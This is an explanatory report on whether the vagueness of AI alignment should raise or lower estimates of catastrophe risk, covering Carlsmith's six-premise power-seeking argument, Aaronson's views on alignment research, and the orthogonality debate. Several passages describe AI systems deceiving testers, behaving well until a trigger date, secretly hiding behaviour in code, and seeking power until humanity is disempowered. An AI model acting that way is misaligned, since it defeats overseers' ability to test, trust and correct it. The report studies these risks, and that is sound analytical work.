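# Whether the ill-posedness of AI alignment lowers or raises estimates of catastrophe risk

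## What the dispute is about and the terms it uses

AI alignment is the problem of making an artificial intelligence (AI) system try to do what the people responsible for it intend. Researchers began working on it because they expected AI systems to become far more capable than people, and because a very capable system with the wrong goals might do irreversible damage. In this report, "catastrophe" means the worst such damage by AI: human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future.

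People sometimes agree that alignment is not a well-posed problem but disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. In *Is AI Alignment Possible?*, Vinding (2018) argued that alignment is less well-defined than many people think and that nobody could solve it with any precision, even in principle. He wrote that humans disagree about values and that even a single person's preferences are hard to transfer into a machine.

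Some critics conclude from the ill-posedness of alignment that the danger is overstated. They argue that the case for expecting a catastrophe depends on claims about what misaligned systems will do, and that those claims deserve little confidence if nobody can say what "misaligned" means. In their view, anyone who raised their estimate because of that case should lower it again.

Some alignment researchers conclude that ill-posedness makes catastrophe more likely. A team that cannot state its goal cannot check whether it has met it, and companies may build very capable systems before anyone can state the goal. They would then probably fail to align those systems, and they may get only one attempt.

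Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies alignment, argues in this second direction, as does the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Quanta Magazine quotes Russell as saying that a highly competent machine, combined with people who specify their preferences imperfectly, is enough to assure catastrophe.

The two conclusions address slightly different questions. The critics ask how much support a belief has, and the researchers ask how likely a piece of work is to succeed. Both could be partly right, in which case the overall change in the risk estimate depends on which effect is larger.

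### Alignment, and what counts as failing at it

Definitions of alignment overlap but differ. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) frames the problem in terms of behaviour, as how to create agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano uses a narrower notion, "intent alignment", in which a system is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. This report uses a definition close to Christiano's, under which an aligned system can still fail at what it is trying to do.

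*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, makes the same distinction with an example from finance. An AI system designed to make money on the stock market might lose money because it misjudges a share price. The loss is unintended, but Carlsmith does not call the behaviour misaligned, because the system was pursuing the goal its designer had in mind. He reserves that word for unintended behaviour caused by a problem with the system's objectives. Even misaligned behaviour may fall far short of catastrophe. In his example, a system running an electrical grid supplies only one of two towns during certain storms because of a flaw in its objectives. People could suffer badly, but the failure would not threaten humanity's future.

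Broader definitions don't tie alignment to a particular designer or user. Vinding starts from what he describes as the usual rough definition, which is making powerful AI do what "we humans" want. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, compares several definitions of misalignment and finds that they share a focus on goals or behaviour that are unintended, or undesirable from a human perspective. He points out that a system would be misaligned in this sense if it set slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. Under the broad definition, advanced systems are therefore almost certain to be misaligned, but much more argument is needed to show that a misaligned system is dangerous.

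The choice of definition also affects what a proof of ill-posedness would show. Carlsmith notes that alignment in his sense does not require a system to share all of its designer's values. A house-cleaning robot, for example, need not know its owner's views on politics or romantic partners. Proving that nobody can write down human values would therefore bear on the broad definition, but applying that result to Carlsmith's definition would require a further argument.

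### The argument for danger and the alignment task

People often use "the alignment problem" to mean two different things, which this report names separately. The argument for danger is the chain of premises that leads from building advanced AI to a catastrophe, and people believe it to varying degrees. The alignment task is the practical job of preventing that catastrophe by making AI systems aligned, which could succeed or fail.

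*Defending Alignment*, a commentary on work by Cappelen and colleagues, gives a very short version of the argument for AI catastrophe. This version has two premises: AI systems will keep improving until they are extremely powerful, and if they become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity. Neither premise uses the word "alignment", so the objection that the word is vague doesn't apply to them as worded. But it does apply to a common reason given for the second premise, which is that the powerful systems would have misaligned goals.

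Failing at the alignment task is also different from suffering a catastrophe. Carlsmith's later essay *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* describes avoiding the problem and handling it as two ways to escape catastrophe without solving it. Solving the problem would mean building superintelligent agents (systems vastly better than human experts at almost any cognitive task), becoming able to draw out their main useful abilities safely, and gaining the main benefits without losing control. Avoiding it would mean never building such agents. Handling it would mean building them and staying safe, but being able to use them only for limited work, such as mathematics, or under tight restrictions.

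Catastrophe is also possible if the alignment task succeeds. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, warns against confusing control over an artificial superintelligence (ASI) with safety from it. A perfectly obedient system could still give enormous destructive power to people willing to use it. So the probability that the alignment task fails and the probability of catastrophe are separate quantities, and inferring the second from the first requires further assumptions.

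### Carlsmith's six premises

Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, review two influential arguments that AI could pose catastrophic risks, one of which concerns power-seeking. It holds that power helps with almost any goal, so a capable planner with a flawed goal will tend to seek more power than people meant it to have. Carlsmith's 2021 report states this argument in detail and assigns a probability to each step, which makes it easier to see which step a criticism affects.

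The premises concern what Carlsmith calls APS systems, which outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or military strategy. These systems also make plans to achieve objectives, and they have a reasonably accurate understanding of how gaining power over people would affect those plans. Each credence (a degree of belief, expressed as a probability) refers to events by 2070 and assumes that the earlier premises are true. The short labels in the table are Thorstad's.

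| Premise | Credence | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility: building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty: systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Power-seeking: some deployed systems do seek power in this way, with more than $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 13.5% |
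| Disempowerment: the power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: that loss amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the final product to about 5%. He uses "existential catastrophe" to mean, roughly, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to human civilisation, and his last premise allows for a future run by AI systems that turns out well. This report counts permanent loss of control as a catastrophe whether or not the result has value, so the matching figure is the 5.4% one line above. The difference is too small to matter given the uncertainty in the other numbers.

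Carlsmith's premise on alignment difficulty uses a fairly modest standard, which is that a system avoids unintended power-seeking on the inputs it will in fact receive. He expects it to be very difficult to meet the far stricter standard of good behaviour on every input that physics allows. He puts 40% on alignment being difficult even by the modest standard. He is uncertain because selecting hard against visible power-seeking during training might do much to prevent it, and he expects ordinary testing to expose many problems unless the system actively deceives its testers. He also thinks developers might deploy misaligned systems anyway, because they misjudge how well they can control a profitable system or because competitors press them. He gives disempowerment 40% as well, because a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six Hurricane Katrinas, falls far short of the end of human power.

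Carlsmith asks readers to hold the numbers "very lightly". When he put low and high values into the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Using many premises can also make the estimate too low, since people hesitate to give any single premise a very high probability and each extra one reduces the product. To guard against this, he recast the argument in three premises, with credences of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again arrived at about 5%, though he concedes that by then he was used to thinking in terms of six. A power-seeking catastrophe could also happen even if one of the premises were false, so he treats the product as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two.

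In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, but the step-by-step credences in the report are still those of 2021. When he moved to the AI company Anthropic in November 2025, he wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he was substantially more worried about existential risk from misalignment than what he took to be the median view there. The six figures are used here to show how the total changes when one step changes. They are not a current forecast, because Carlsmith has moved away from the total they multiply to and because, as Nielsen stresses, well-informed people differ enormously about the risk.

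### Well-posed and ill-posed problems

In 1902, the French mathematician Jacques Hadamard set out the conditions for a well-posed problem. A solution must exist, it must be unique, and it must change little when the data change little. A problem that fails any of these conditions is ill-posed.

Existence can fail even in a simple seating plan. A host wants to seat three guests in a row so that each sits next to both of the others. The guests at the two ends are two places apart, so no arrangement works, however clever the host is. The host would have to change the request, perhaps by using a round table.

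A receipt that reads "coffee and cake, £10" illustrates a failure of uniqueness, because the coffee could have cost £3 or £4, for example. More careful arithmetic can't determine the price, but a second receipt for two coffees and a cake would.

A problem is stable if small errors in the data cause only small changes in the answer. Suppose a navigation app estimates that a trip takes 41 minutes by the coast and 42 inland. If an error in the traffic data adds two minutes to the coastal estimate, the app recommends an entirely different road. This does little harm, because the driver loses only about a minute. Instability does serious harm only when the answers it switches between have very different consequences.

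Many people use "ill-posed" more loosely, for a problem that nobody can state precisely, such as how to bring up a child well. Hadamard's conditions have nothing definite to apply to there, because there is no agreed list of what the parents have to work with and no agreed test of the result. Parents still recognise many ways of failing. Vinding's phrase "less well-defined" belongs partly to this looser use. So does "deconfusion", the aim on which MIRI focused its research in 2018, according to its *november 2018 newsletter* (2018). LessWrong's *Deconfusion* page quotes MIRI's explanation of the word as reaching the point where one can think about a topic without "continuously accidentally spouting nonsense".

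To show that alignment is ill-posed in Hadamard's strict sense, someone has to state a version of the problem and show which condition it fails. The loose sense requires only that attempts to state the problem precisely keep failing, though a good statement may exist that nobody has found yet.

### What it takes to raise or lower an estimate

A claim raises an estimate of catastrophe risk if it is more likely to be true in worlds where catastrophe happens than in worlds where it doesn't, and lowers the estimate if it is less likely to be true there, regardless of how alarming it sounds.

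The likelihood-ratio rule, which is Bayes' theorem written in odds, puts a size on the change:

odds after = odds before × (probability of the claim if catastrophe happens ÷ probability of the claim if it does not)

Suppose a person puts the probability of catastrophe at 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9. They then learn something they would have given a 60% chance if the world were heading for catastrophe and a 30% chance if it were not. The ratio of these chances is 2, so the odds double to 2 to 9, and the probability rises to 2/11, or about 18%. If the 60% and 30% were swapped, the ratio would be one half, so the odds would fall to 1 to 18 and the probability to about 5%.

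If the two probabilities are equal, the ratio is 1 and the estimate doesn't change. That could happen here. Suppose alignment is ill-posed only because people disagree about values. They would disagree in safe worlds as well as in doomed ones, so ill-posedness of this kind would, on its own, be almost no evidence about which kind of world this is. Anyone who argues that ill-posedness should change the estimate has to explain why it would be more common in one kind of world than in the other.

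The critics' conclusion usually depends instead on withdrawing an argument that had raised a person's estimate. The person then returns to a background estimate, the probability they would assign without that argument. If their estimate was 10% and their background estimate is 1%, it falls a lot, but if they have other reasons for a figure near 10%, it hardly changes.

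## Establishing what is said to be ill-posed

Someone who says "alignment is ill-posed" may be finding fault with the argument for danger, the probability of catastrophe, the alignment task, or the prospects for research on that task. Each of these claims affects an estimate of catastrophe risk differently, so the first step is to establish which one the speaker means.

Doctors who call a disease "poorly understood" could also mean several things. They may disagree about what counts as having it, or not know how likely it is to kill a patient. They may not know what a cure would involve, or have no way to study the disease in a laboratory. A patient who hears only "poorly understood" can't tell whether to worry more or less.

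Critics who lower their estimates of AI risk usually say that the argument for danger is ill-posed, while researchers who raise theirs say that the alignment task is. If the probability of catastrophe is itself ill-posed, any estimate, high or low, is harder to defend. Poor research prospects are mainly a reason to spend time and money elsewhere, though they can also raise the estimate if people are relying on that research to prevent a catastrophe.

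### Six forms of the claim

The table divides these defects into six forms. The premises are the ones in Carlsmith's 2021 argument, and the typical sentences are only illustrations.

| Form | Where the defect lies | Typical sentence | Premise it touches | Question that identifies it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague terms in the argument | Argument for danger | "Nobody can say what 'misaligned' means, so the warnings mean little." | Whichever premise relies on the vague term, often power-seeking | Would the objection disappear if the argument described events instead of using the term? |
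| No agreed way to assign the probability | Probability | "Any figure for extinction by AI is a guess." | None in particular, since it concerns the credences on all six | Would the objection remain if everyone agreed on what each premise meant? |
| No precise statement of the task | Alignment task | "Nobody can write down what an aligned system would be." | Alignment difficulty | Would a good definition of success remove the objection? |
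| No target that can be met | Alignment task | "People's values conflict, so no system can satisfy them all." | Alignment difficulty | Would the objection remain even with a perfect definition? |
| Data that fit several goals | Alignment task | "Good behaviour in training doesn't show which goal a system has learned." | Alignment difficulty and power-seeking | Could systems with different goals have passed all the same tests? |
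| A system that does not exist yet | Prospects for research | "Nobody can make a machine safe before knowing how it will work." | Alignment difficulty, or possibility if the speaker doubts that anyone will build it | Would the objection disappear once someone built the system? |

The outcome, as well as the steps that lead to it, can be vaguely defined. In *On being wrong about AI* (2023), the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson doubts that people know what should count as "AI doom". He imagines commentators arguing, on humanity's last day, over whether a president, a dictator or an advisory AI system decided to launch the missiles. Even if they agreed on every event, they could still disagree about whether AI was to blame.

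Estimates of catastrophe risk can depend heavily on how the question is worded. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023), Aaronson gave a probability of about 2% that the race to build generative AI would play a central causal role in human extinction. He gave a far higher probability to an existential catastrophe of any kind this century, and he expected AI to be involved in some way if one happened.

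People who agree on the event may still have no agreed way to choose its probability. Aaronson later joked that he had reached 2% by taking the geometric mean (the square root of the product) of two opinions about what was sane. He attributed one, 50%, to his friends in the rationalist community, where worry about AI is common, and the other, 0.1%, to all his other friends. The calculation does give about 2%, but it would have given about 7% if the second figure had been 1%.

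A missing statement of the task is a different problem, as a theorem from 1990 shows. Aaronson discussed it in a 2023 interview with Filan, who hosts a podcast on alignment. A weak checker can use a clever sequence of questions to confirm a far stronger machine's claim that White can always win at chess, without having to trust the machine. The method works because mathematicians can define a win exactly. Aaronson tried to extend it to an AI system that loves humanity, but it remained an analogy because nobody has a comparable definition of loving humanity. Someone might still find one. Aaronson pointed out that mathematicians in the 1700s would probably have thought it hopeless to define "proof" exactly, yet logicians did so in the early twentieth century.

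If people's values conflict, even a perfect definition of each person's values would not resolve the conflict. Vinding's argument is partly about this difficulty. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways to Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) separates the question of how to get AI systems to act in accordance with our values from the question of what those values should be. When Aaronson announced in *OpenAI!* (2022) that he was going to work on AI safety, a reader objected that people's values conflict. Aaronson replied that people can usefully try to make AI's effects good even while they disagree about what counts as good. His reply is most convincing for outcomes that nearly everyone rejects, such as extinction.

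Even when a target is clear and achievable, the evidence may not show whether a system is aiming at it. In the slides *Reform AI Alignment*, Aaronson (2023) illustrates this with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. An emerald is "grue" if it is green until 1 January 2030 and blue from then on. Every emerald examined so far fits "grue" as well as "green", and examining more before 2030 won't show which description is right. Similarly, a system that planned to behave well until a certain date would pass every test before that date. Aaronson suspects that the solution is to prefer explanations that use few ingredients, as common training methods already do to some extent.

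Unlike most objections, the objection that a system doesn't exist yet would no longer apply once the system was built. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has raised this kind of objection, and so has Aaronson, whose case shows how a claim about research differs from a claim about danger.

### An objection to working on alignment

In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* (2022), Aaronson explained why he had kept his distance from alignment research, which he had known about since around 2006. He was willing to suppose that a superintelligent AI might one day decide to kill everyone, and that people would be about as powerless to stop it as chimpanzees are to stop people. But he objected, "What do you want me to do about it?"

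His audience belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He reminded them that a problem has to be both big and tractable, meaning that some programme of work can make progress on it.

In Aaronson's experience, progress in science requires either experiments (or other observations) or a rigorous mathematical theory, because researchers can use either to discover that they have gone wrong. His own field, quantum computing, had few experiments on an interesting scale for decades, but it had an exact theory of what a quantum computer would be, so researchers could prove theorems about machines that nobody had built. Deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI systems, has almost no theory that explains its success, he told Filan, but its researchers can try things and see what works.

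He thought alignment had neither. He feared that without any outside check, researchers would end up working on whatever their most influential leaders called important.

His argument has five steps:

1. A science can hardly make progress without experiments or a mathematical theory.
2. Alignment research has neither.
3. So alignment research will probably not make progress.
4. Scientists should work on problems where they can make progress.
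5. So scientists should not work on alignment yet.

None of these steps involves the probability of catastrophe, so someone who put it at 1% and someone who put it at 90% could both accept the whole argument. Aaronson told Filan that he had never thought very powerful AI was impossible, and that a problem could be the most important in the world and still leave scientists with no way to make progress on it.

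The argument can be criticized even as advice about what to work on, because somebody has to develop a field's first experiments and theories. Paul Christiano, once Aaronson's student, was doing early theoretical work on alignment while Aaronson stayed away. Aaronson defended his delay by saying he knew of almost no research programme that had succeeded over decades against opposition from mainstream science. He thought the best time to join a fringe subject was when a path into the mainstream became visible. He admitted that this defence might be self-serving.

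### Why he changed his mind in 2022

In June 2022, Aaronson announced that he would spend a year at OpenAI working on the theory of AI safety. Readers of his blog had asked what it would take for him to work on alignment, and he had answered that he would need a technical question, even a small one, that he might be able to answer. Jan Leike, who led safety research at OpenAI, saw the exchange and told him that the company had such questions.

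Aaronson gave two reasons for his new optimism about the field. Christiano and others had laid the foundations of a mathematical theory, although he called it as primitive as the Web was in 1992. The more important reason was that researchers could now test their ideas on systems such as GPT-3, which writes text, and DALL-E 2, which makes images. In his lecture that autumn, he called this the key change of the previous three years. Researchers could see what happened when a company released a system, try a safety measure and find out whether it worked.

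Aaronson's main project at OpenAI was a text watermark, which hides a statistical signal in a model's choice of words so that anyone with the secret key can later show that the model wrote the text. He could prove how much text a detector would need, and a prototype worked on a few hundred tokens (words or parts of words). The problem was tractable, but small compared with human extinction. Aaronson reports in *Theory and AI Alignment* (2025) that colleagues sometimes tell him they care about stopping a superintelligence, not about students who cheat on essays.

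Filan put a stronger version of this complaint to Aaronson. He suggested that the frightening problems may appear only in systems clever enough to anticipate their developers' aims and deceive them, so experiments on weaker systems might teach researchers little. Aaronson conceded that humanity would probably be doomed if AI went abruptly from harmless to secretly plotting. He preferred a scenario in which deceit develops gradually, calling it "both more plausible and also more productive to work on". Only its plausibility bears on the size of the danger, because being easier to study doesn't make a scenario more likely.

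As evidence that it was plausible, he described an attempt to get GPT to write a sorting program that secretly treated the number five differently. The model named the telltale part of the code "not five", and he compared its skill at deceit to a preschooler's. The example shows that one early model was bad at deceit, but it is weaker evidence that developers will notice every later stage.

The new AI systems convinced him that research could make progress, and they also made worrying about human-level AI seem "more like prudence than like science fiction".

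When Aaronson explained in 2023 why he wasn't more frightened, he used arguments about AI itself. He doubted that a vastly intelligent system would easily end up devoted to an arbitrary goal such as making paperclips, and he thought future systems might have partial or changeable goals. Those arguments bear on Carlsmith's power-seeking premise and could lower an estimate of the risk in a way that his earlier complaint about the lack of experiments and theory could not.

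His change of mind also did not depend on anyone having solved the problem. In late 2025, Aaronson still described progress in alignment as almost entirely empirical, and he noted the fear that methods which work only by trial and error will fail against a superintelligence. The alignment team at UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, similarly writes in its research agenda that no known technical safeguard is reliable beyond artificial general intelligence (AI that roughly matches people across intellectual tasks). But the team expects to turn many of the gaps in current methods into well-defined smaller problems. Parts of alignment can therefore be tractable while the whole remains unsolved, and perhaps unstated.

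### Mistaking an intractable problem for a small danger

The most common error is to infer "this will not happen" from "no one can make progress on this". People often make this mistake because of phrases such as "it's not worth worrying about", which can mean either that worrying won't help or that the danger is small.

Suppose geologists have no way to stop a volcano from erupting. The people who live below it would be wise not to pay for research on stopping it, but they would have learned nothing about whether it will erupt, and they could still move away. Similarly, governments could still restrict or slow AI development, a response that Aaronson mentioned in his lecture and placed outside technical research.

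The claim that AI risk is too unpredictable to study yet often appears with the claim that the risk is remote. *Reform AI Alignment*, a November 2022 blog post by Aaronson, compared two camps of people who worry about AI. One reader replied that the risk they worry about doesn't exist and probably won't for decades, that its features will surprise everyone if it ever appears, and that studying it now is a waste. If the features are unpredictable, early research may well be wasted, but unpredictability is no reason to think the risk won't appear.

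A lack of research opportunities can be indirect evidence about danger. Before GPT-3, researchers may have had little to experiment on partly because powerful AI was still far off. If so, the lack of experiments was some reason to expect no catastrophe soon. This evidence bears on Carlsmith's possibility premise, and it weakens once researchers have capable systems to study.

Aaronson had a separate doubt about timing. In 2009, he said that human-level AI might, for all he knew, be thousands of years away. He later decided he had been wrong to ask for proof only from people who predicted dramatic change, and not from people who predicted that things would stay the same. He concluded that ignorance about the future does not justify assuming, in practice, that little will change.

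### Mistaking an unstated problem for certain catastrophe

The opposite error is to conclude that AI will kill us because no one can state the alignment problem. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI development, commented on Aaronson's 2022 post that a main reason for pessimism about alignment is people's terrible record of solving problems without feedback from reality. Much the same lack of feedback had kept Aaronson out of the field, but Kokotajlo used it to draw a conclusion about the chance of success.

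That conclusion is reasonable, but predicting catastrophe also requires Carlsmith's other premises. Kokotajlo separately defended some similar claims, arguing, for example, that a sufficiently clever system could get human help through persuasion or by pretending to be friendly.

Carlsmith's figures show how much depends on those other premises. If the failure to state the problem raised his 40% for alignment difficulty to 100% and changed nothing else, the probability of permanent human disempowerment would become:

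65% × 80% × 100% × 65% × 40% ≈ 13.5%

That is two and a half times Carlsmith's original 5.4%, but far from certainty. If nobody can define misalignment, people may also miss early warnings, which would raise the credences in the later premises. But his alignment-difficulty premise also requires that the unsafe systems look attractive to deploy. Developers who admitted that they couldn't state the problem might be less willing to deploy them, which would lower the credence in that premise below 100%.

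A very high estimate usually depends on a further assumption about how capable AI will be. Aaronson told Filan that if AI will exceed people as much as people exceed orangutans, and people will have as little hope of controlling it as orangutans have of controlling people, then those assumptions already make the effort futile. Someone who holds that view would expect a catastrophe even if researchers could state the alignment problem exactly.

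## When vague terms weaken the argument for danger

If an important word changes meaning partway through an argument, every premise can be true and still give no support to the conclusion. For example:

"Feathers are light. Nothing light is dark. So no feathers are dark."

The argument uses "light" to mean "not heavy" in one premise and "pale" in the other, and its conclusion is false because crows have black feathers. The same reasoning leads to the conclusion that a white dove has no dark feathers, which is true. A faulty argument can therefore have a true conclusion, so finding the mistake doesn't tell us whether the conclusion is true or false.

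Some critics find this kind of mistake in the argument for danger. Others distrust the argument because it comes from a field without agreed standards of good work. If either group is right, people should rely on the argument less, and they can use a simple rule from probability theory to work out how far to move their estimates of the risk.

### Whether "intelligence" keeps its meaning

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), the philosophers Müller and Cannon reduce the standard argument to two premises. The "singularity claim" is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The "orthogonality thesis" is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, since a system nobody controls might have goals that lead to human extinction.

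Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The singularity claim is about general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater in virtually every area. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding ways to reach a given goal. If they are right, the premises don't together support the conclusion.

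The obvious fix is to use one meaning of "intelligence" throughout, and Müller and Cannon try both. General intelligence seems to include the ability to think about one's goals. A person brought up to care only about counting grains of sand could decide that this was a poor way to spend a life. A system far more intelligent than any human should be able to do the same, so the orthogonality thesis would need substantial new arguments.

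Instrumental intelligence instead makes the singularity claim harder to defend. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, already achieves its goal better than people do, but it endangers nobody because it models nothing beyond the board. In the usual story of disaster, a more advanced Go program realises that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. To realise this, it has to consider the world beyond the game. Müller and Cannon see no reason why it would then fail to consider that "some things are more important than me winning at Go".

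They conclude that nobody has yet given a sound argument for existential risk from superintelligent AI. They add that they may be wrong or may have missed another argument, and that instrumental AI could do very great damage if people design or use it badly.

Häggström (2021) replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He imagines a superintelligent system whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It could consider whether protecting ecosystems would be a better goal, but its only standard for comparing the two is the number of paperclips. Switching would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it would usually keep its goal. It would switch if, for example, a more powerful AI threatened to destroy every paperclip if it refused and offered a mountain of paperclips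 if it agreed.

Häggström also distinguishes between being able to consider a claim and being able to conclude that it is true. A more intelligent agent is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. Similarly, a Go-playing system could understand the claim that killing everyone has negative utility and still reject it. The claim is false if "utility" means games won and killing everyone doesn't change the number of wins.

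Häggström accepts that his reply could fail. It might fail if there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and any agent that discovers them will act on them. Philosophers dispute all three claims, and Häggström calls their combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". If it were true, the system might well give up paperclips, but people still might not be safe. The true morality might value only pleasure and favour replacing human brains with something that produces it more efficiently. Häggström concludes that the Tall Order lowers the probability of catastrophe, "but not all the way down to zero". He puts it at around 10% for the next hundred years.

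Häggström's reply seems to answer the charge of ambiguity, since his version of the argument uses one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. People can still disagree about whether a very capable system would keep a harmful goal, but they can do so without using the word. Carlsmith's premises largely avoid the word by describing what the systems can do, so a reader who relies on them has little reason to lower an estimate because "intelligence" is ambiguous. A reader who thinks capable systems would reform their own goals does have a reason to lower their credence in his power-seeking premise.

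### What counts as goal-directed

"Goal-directed" may also change meaning during the argument. People often argue that superhuman AI systems will probably be goal-directed, and that goal-directed systems with the wrong goals will try to take control of everything. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) doubts that the term means the same thing in both steps.

The step about taking control is strongest for a utility maximiser, a system that always takes the action it expects to produce the most of what it values. Almost any resource could help such a system a little, so it has some reason to acquire them all.

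But the reasons for expecting goal-directed systems may only support a weaker kind of goal-directedness. One reason is that systems that get things done are commercially valuable, and another is that a system with inconsistent preferences has some reason to make them consistent. Grace describes a range of systems that these pressures might produce. The range has a thermostat at one end and, near the other, a machine that keeps a room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, buying research and building a mining empire. A household robot could be much closer to the thermostat. It could follow a huge number of rules such as "if the body is in the hallway, move north", and tidy the house reliably without ever looking for new methods or trying to improve itself.

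Customers may even prefer less goal-directed systems. If utility maximisers tend to cause great destruction when their goals are slightly wrong, they will probably cause smaller problems too. Grace notes that employers often prefer staff who follow rules predictably to staff who promote the company's success in unforeseen ways. An AI system running Walmart's business might plan and forecast like a good manager without ever producing a plan to manipulate everybody's brains with tiny machines.

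The argument has a gap because nobody knows how strongly these pressures push towards goal-directedness, or how much goal-directedness would be dangerous. Grace wrote in 2022, before companies widely sold AI agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Demand for these agents shows that customers want some goal-directedness, but not that they want anything close to a utility maximiser.

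In Carlsmith's version of the argument, Grace's doubt applies to the 80% for incentives, because the systems he describes make plans, and to the 65% for power-seeking. Halving either figure would lower his 5.4% estimate to 2.7%.

Grace also calls "control", "power" and "alignment with human values" vague. She guesses that people could clarify these terms without undermining the argument, but she isn't sure. If she is wrong, the worry may come to look like the "population bomb", a compelling abstract argument whose prediction failed because it didn't fit reality well enough. Despite all her objections, she considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, though she doesn't see why anyone would think it overwhelmingly likely.

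### Cowen's demand for a mathematical model

Anyone who builds a mathematical model has to give each term one meaning and write down their assumptions. In 2023, the economist Tyler Cowen complained that the people most worried about AI had not built one. The forum post *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* quotes his remarks on the podcast EconTalk. He said he had asked many well-informed people for a model of how the world is supposed to end, and had concluded that after about 20 years of serious discussion "there isn't a single model done". By contrast, he said, there are many models of COVID and climate change, which people can inspect and test against data.

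The podcast's description of the episode, which Cowen (2023) reproduces in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, gives a milder version of his conclusion. In that version, the worriers "need to make a more convincing case" and are too willing to give the state more power to reduce an uncertain risk.

Cowen had explained his distrust of long arguments about AI in a blog post that March, *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023). Nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would lead to, and he thought nobody could foresee the effects of AI either. He also suspected that arguing about the future makes people pessimistic, because it is much easier to describe everything being destroyed than how a changed world would work. He singled out nine-part arguments built on new concepts from LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk. He still supported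 work on alignment and had funded some of it.

Commenters on the forum post disagreed about whether a model would help. One had built a simple model in which alignment improves at first, then collapses once AI systems become better at deceiving people than people are at overseeing them. The commenter said Cowen agreed that it was cool but not evidence. Another suggested Carlsmith's report but doubted that Cowen would like it. A third thought the demand for a model was misguided, because so little is known about the technology's future that any model would be a "pretense of knowledge".

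The simple model's terms may be perfectly clear, but it predicts a collapse because its author assumed that deception would overtake oversight. Carlsmith's report meets more of Cowen's demand, but its numbers are his own judgements rather than estimates derived from data.

COVID modellers could compare their forecasts with the next week's cases, but nobody can check a forecast of extinction this way. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) suggest a partial substitute in *Probing the Improbable*. If a method for estimating the probability of a disaster also predicts smaller, more common disasters, researchers can check how often those happen. Carlsmith's power-seeking premise allows a crude version of this check because it predicts more than a trillion dollars of damage, which people could observe before any final loss of control.

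The lack of a model is a good reason to distrust precise or confident figures. But Scott Alexander, in a reply to Tyler Cowen called *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, warned against concluding that things will be fine because nobody has any idea what will happen. Cowen's position was more careful than that. He called existential risk from AI a distant possibility, like every other specific future. Even if he is right that each specific scenario is unlikely, many different scenarios could end in catastrophe.

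### How far to trust a pre-paradigmatic field

Another argument for lowering an estimate applies even if no one finds a particular mistake. One commenter on LessWrong said that alignment researchers sometimes call their own field pre-paradigmatic, meaning that it has no agreed problems, methods or standards of good work, and argued that outsiders should therefore give it little credence.

The commenter placed fields on a line from mathematics to chemistry before atomic theory, with alignment fairly close to early chemistry and current machine learning research nearer to mathematics. The commenter thought it almost certain that people would eventually discard more than 80% of alignment's intellectual output, and suggested that 80% might even be a good result for such a field. Few outsiders would want to spend time on such work.

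Another commenter accepted this description and said an important reason for it is that preventing an existential risk can't be an experimental science, since nobody can test precautions by repeatedly letting humanity die out. For some risks, such as asteroid impacts, established physics can replace experiments. AI has no comparable theory, and this commenter, like Filan, doubted that experiments on weaker systems would settle the matter. The first commenter agreed.

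The 80% figure is a guess about everything the field produces. Early chemists believed that burning things released a substance called phlogiston. Later chemists rejected that theory, but fire had been dangerous all along. Researchers could likewise abandon most of today's alignment concepts and still find that the danger was real.

Alignment researchers propose safeguards as well as warning of danger, and the same doubt applies to both. Someone who dismisses the warnings because the field is immature, but trusts it to make AI safe, is applying the criticism selectively.

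The commenter also conceded that if the arguments for a high probability of doom are entirely separate from the field of alignment, the field's immaturity doesn't discredit them, and machine-learning engineers should care about alignment even though it is pre-paradigmatic. But the commenter was "quite uncertain" that the arguments are separate.

A simple version of the argument for danger predates the field of alignment research by decades. Häggström quotes Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. Müller and Cannon quote the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. That doesn't make Turing and Good right, and later writers supplied important parts of the modern argument, including the orthogonality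 thesis. But someone who distrusts the field entirely would still have to consider the older version.

### What doubt about an argument does to an estimate

Ord and colleagues wrote mainly about the opposite case, in which experts calculate that a disaster is extremely unlikely. Their main example was the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared might create a black hole and destroy the Earth.

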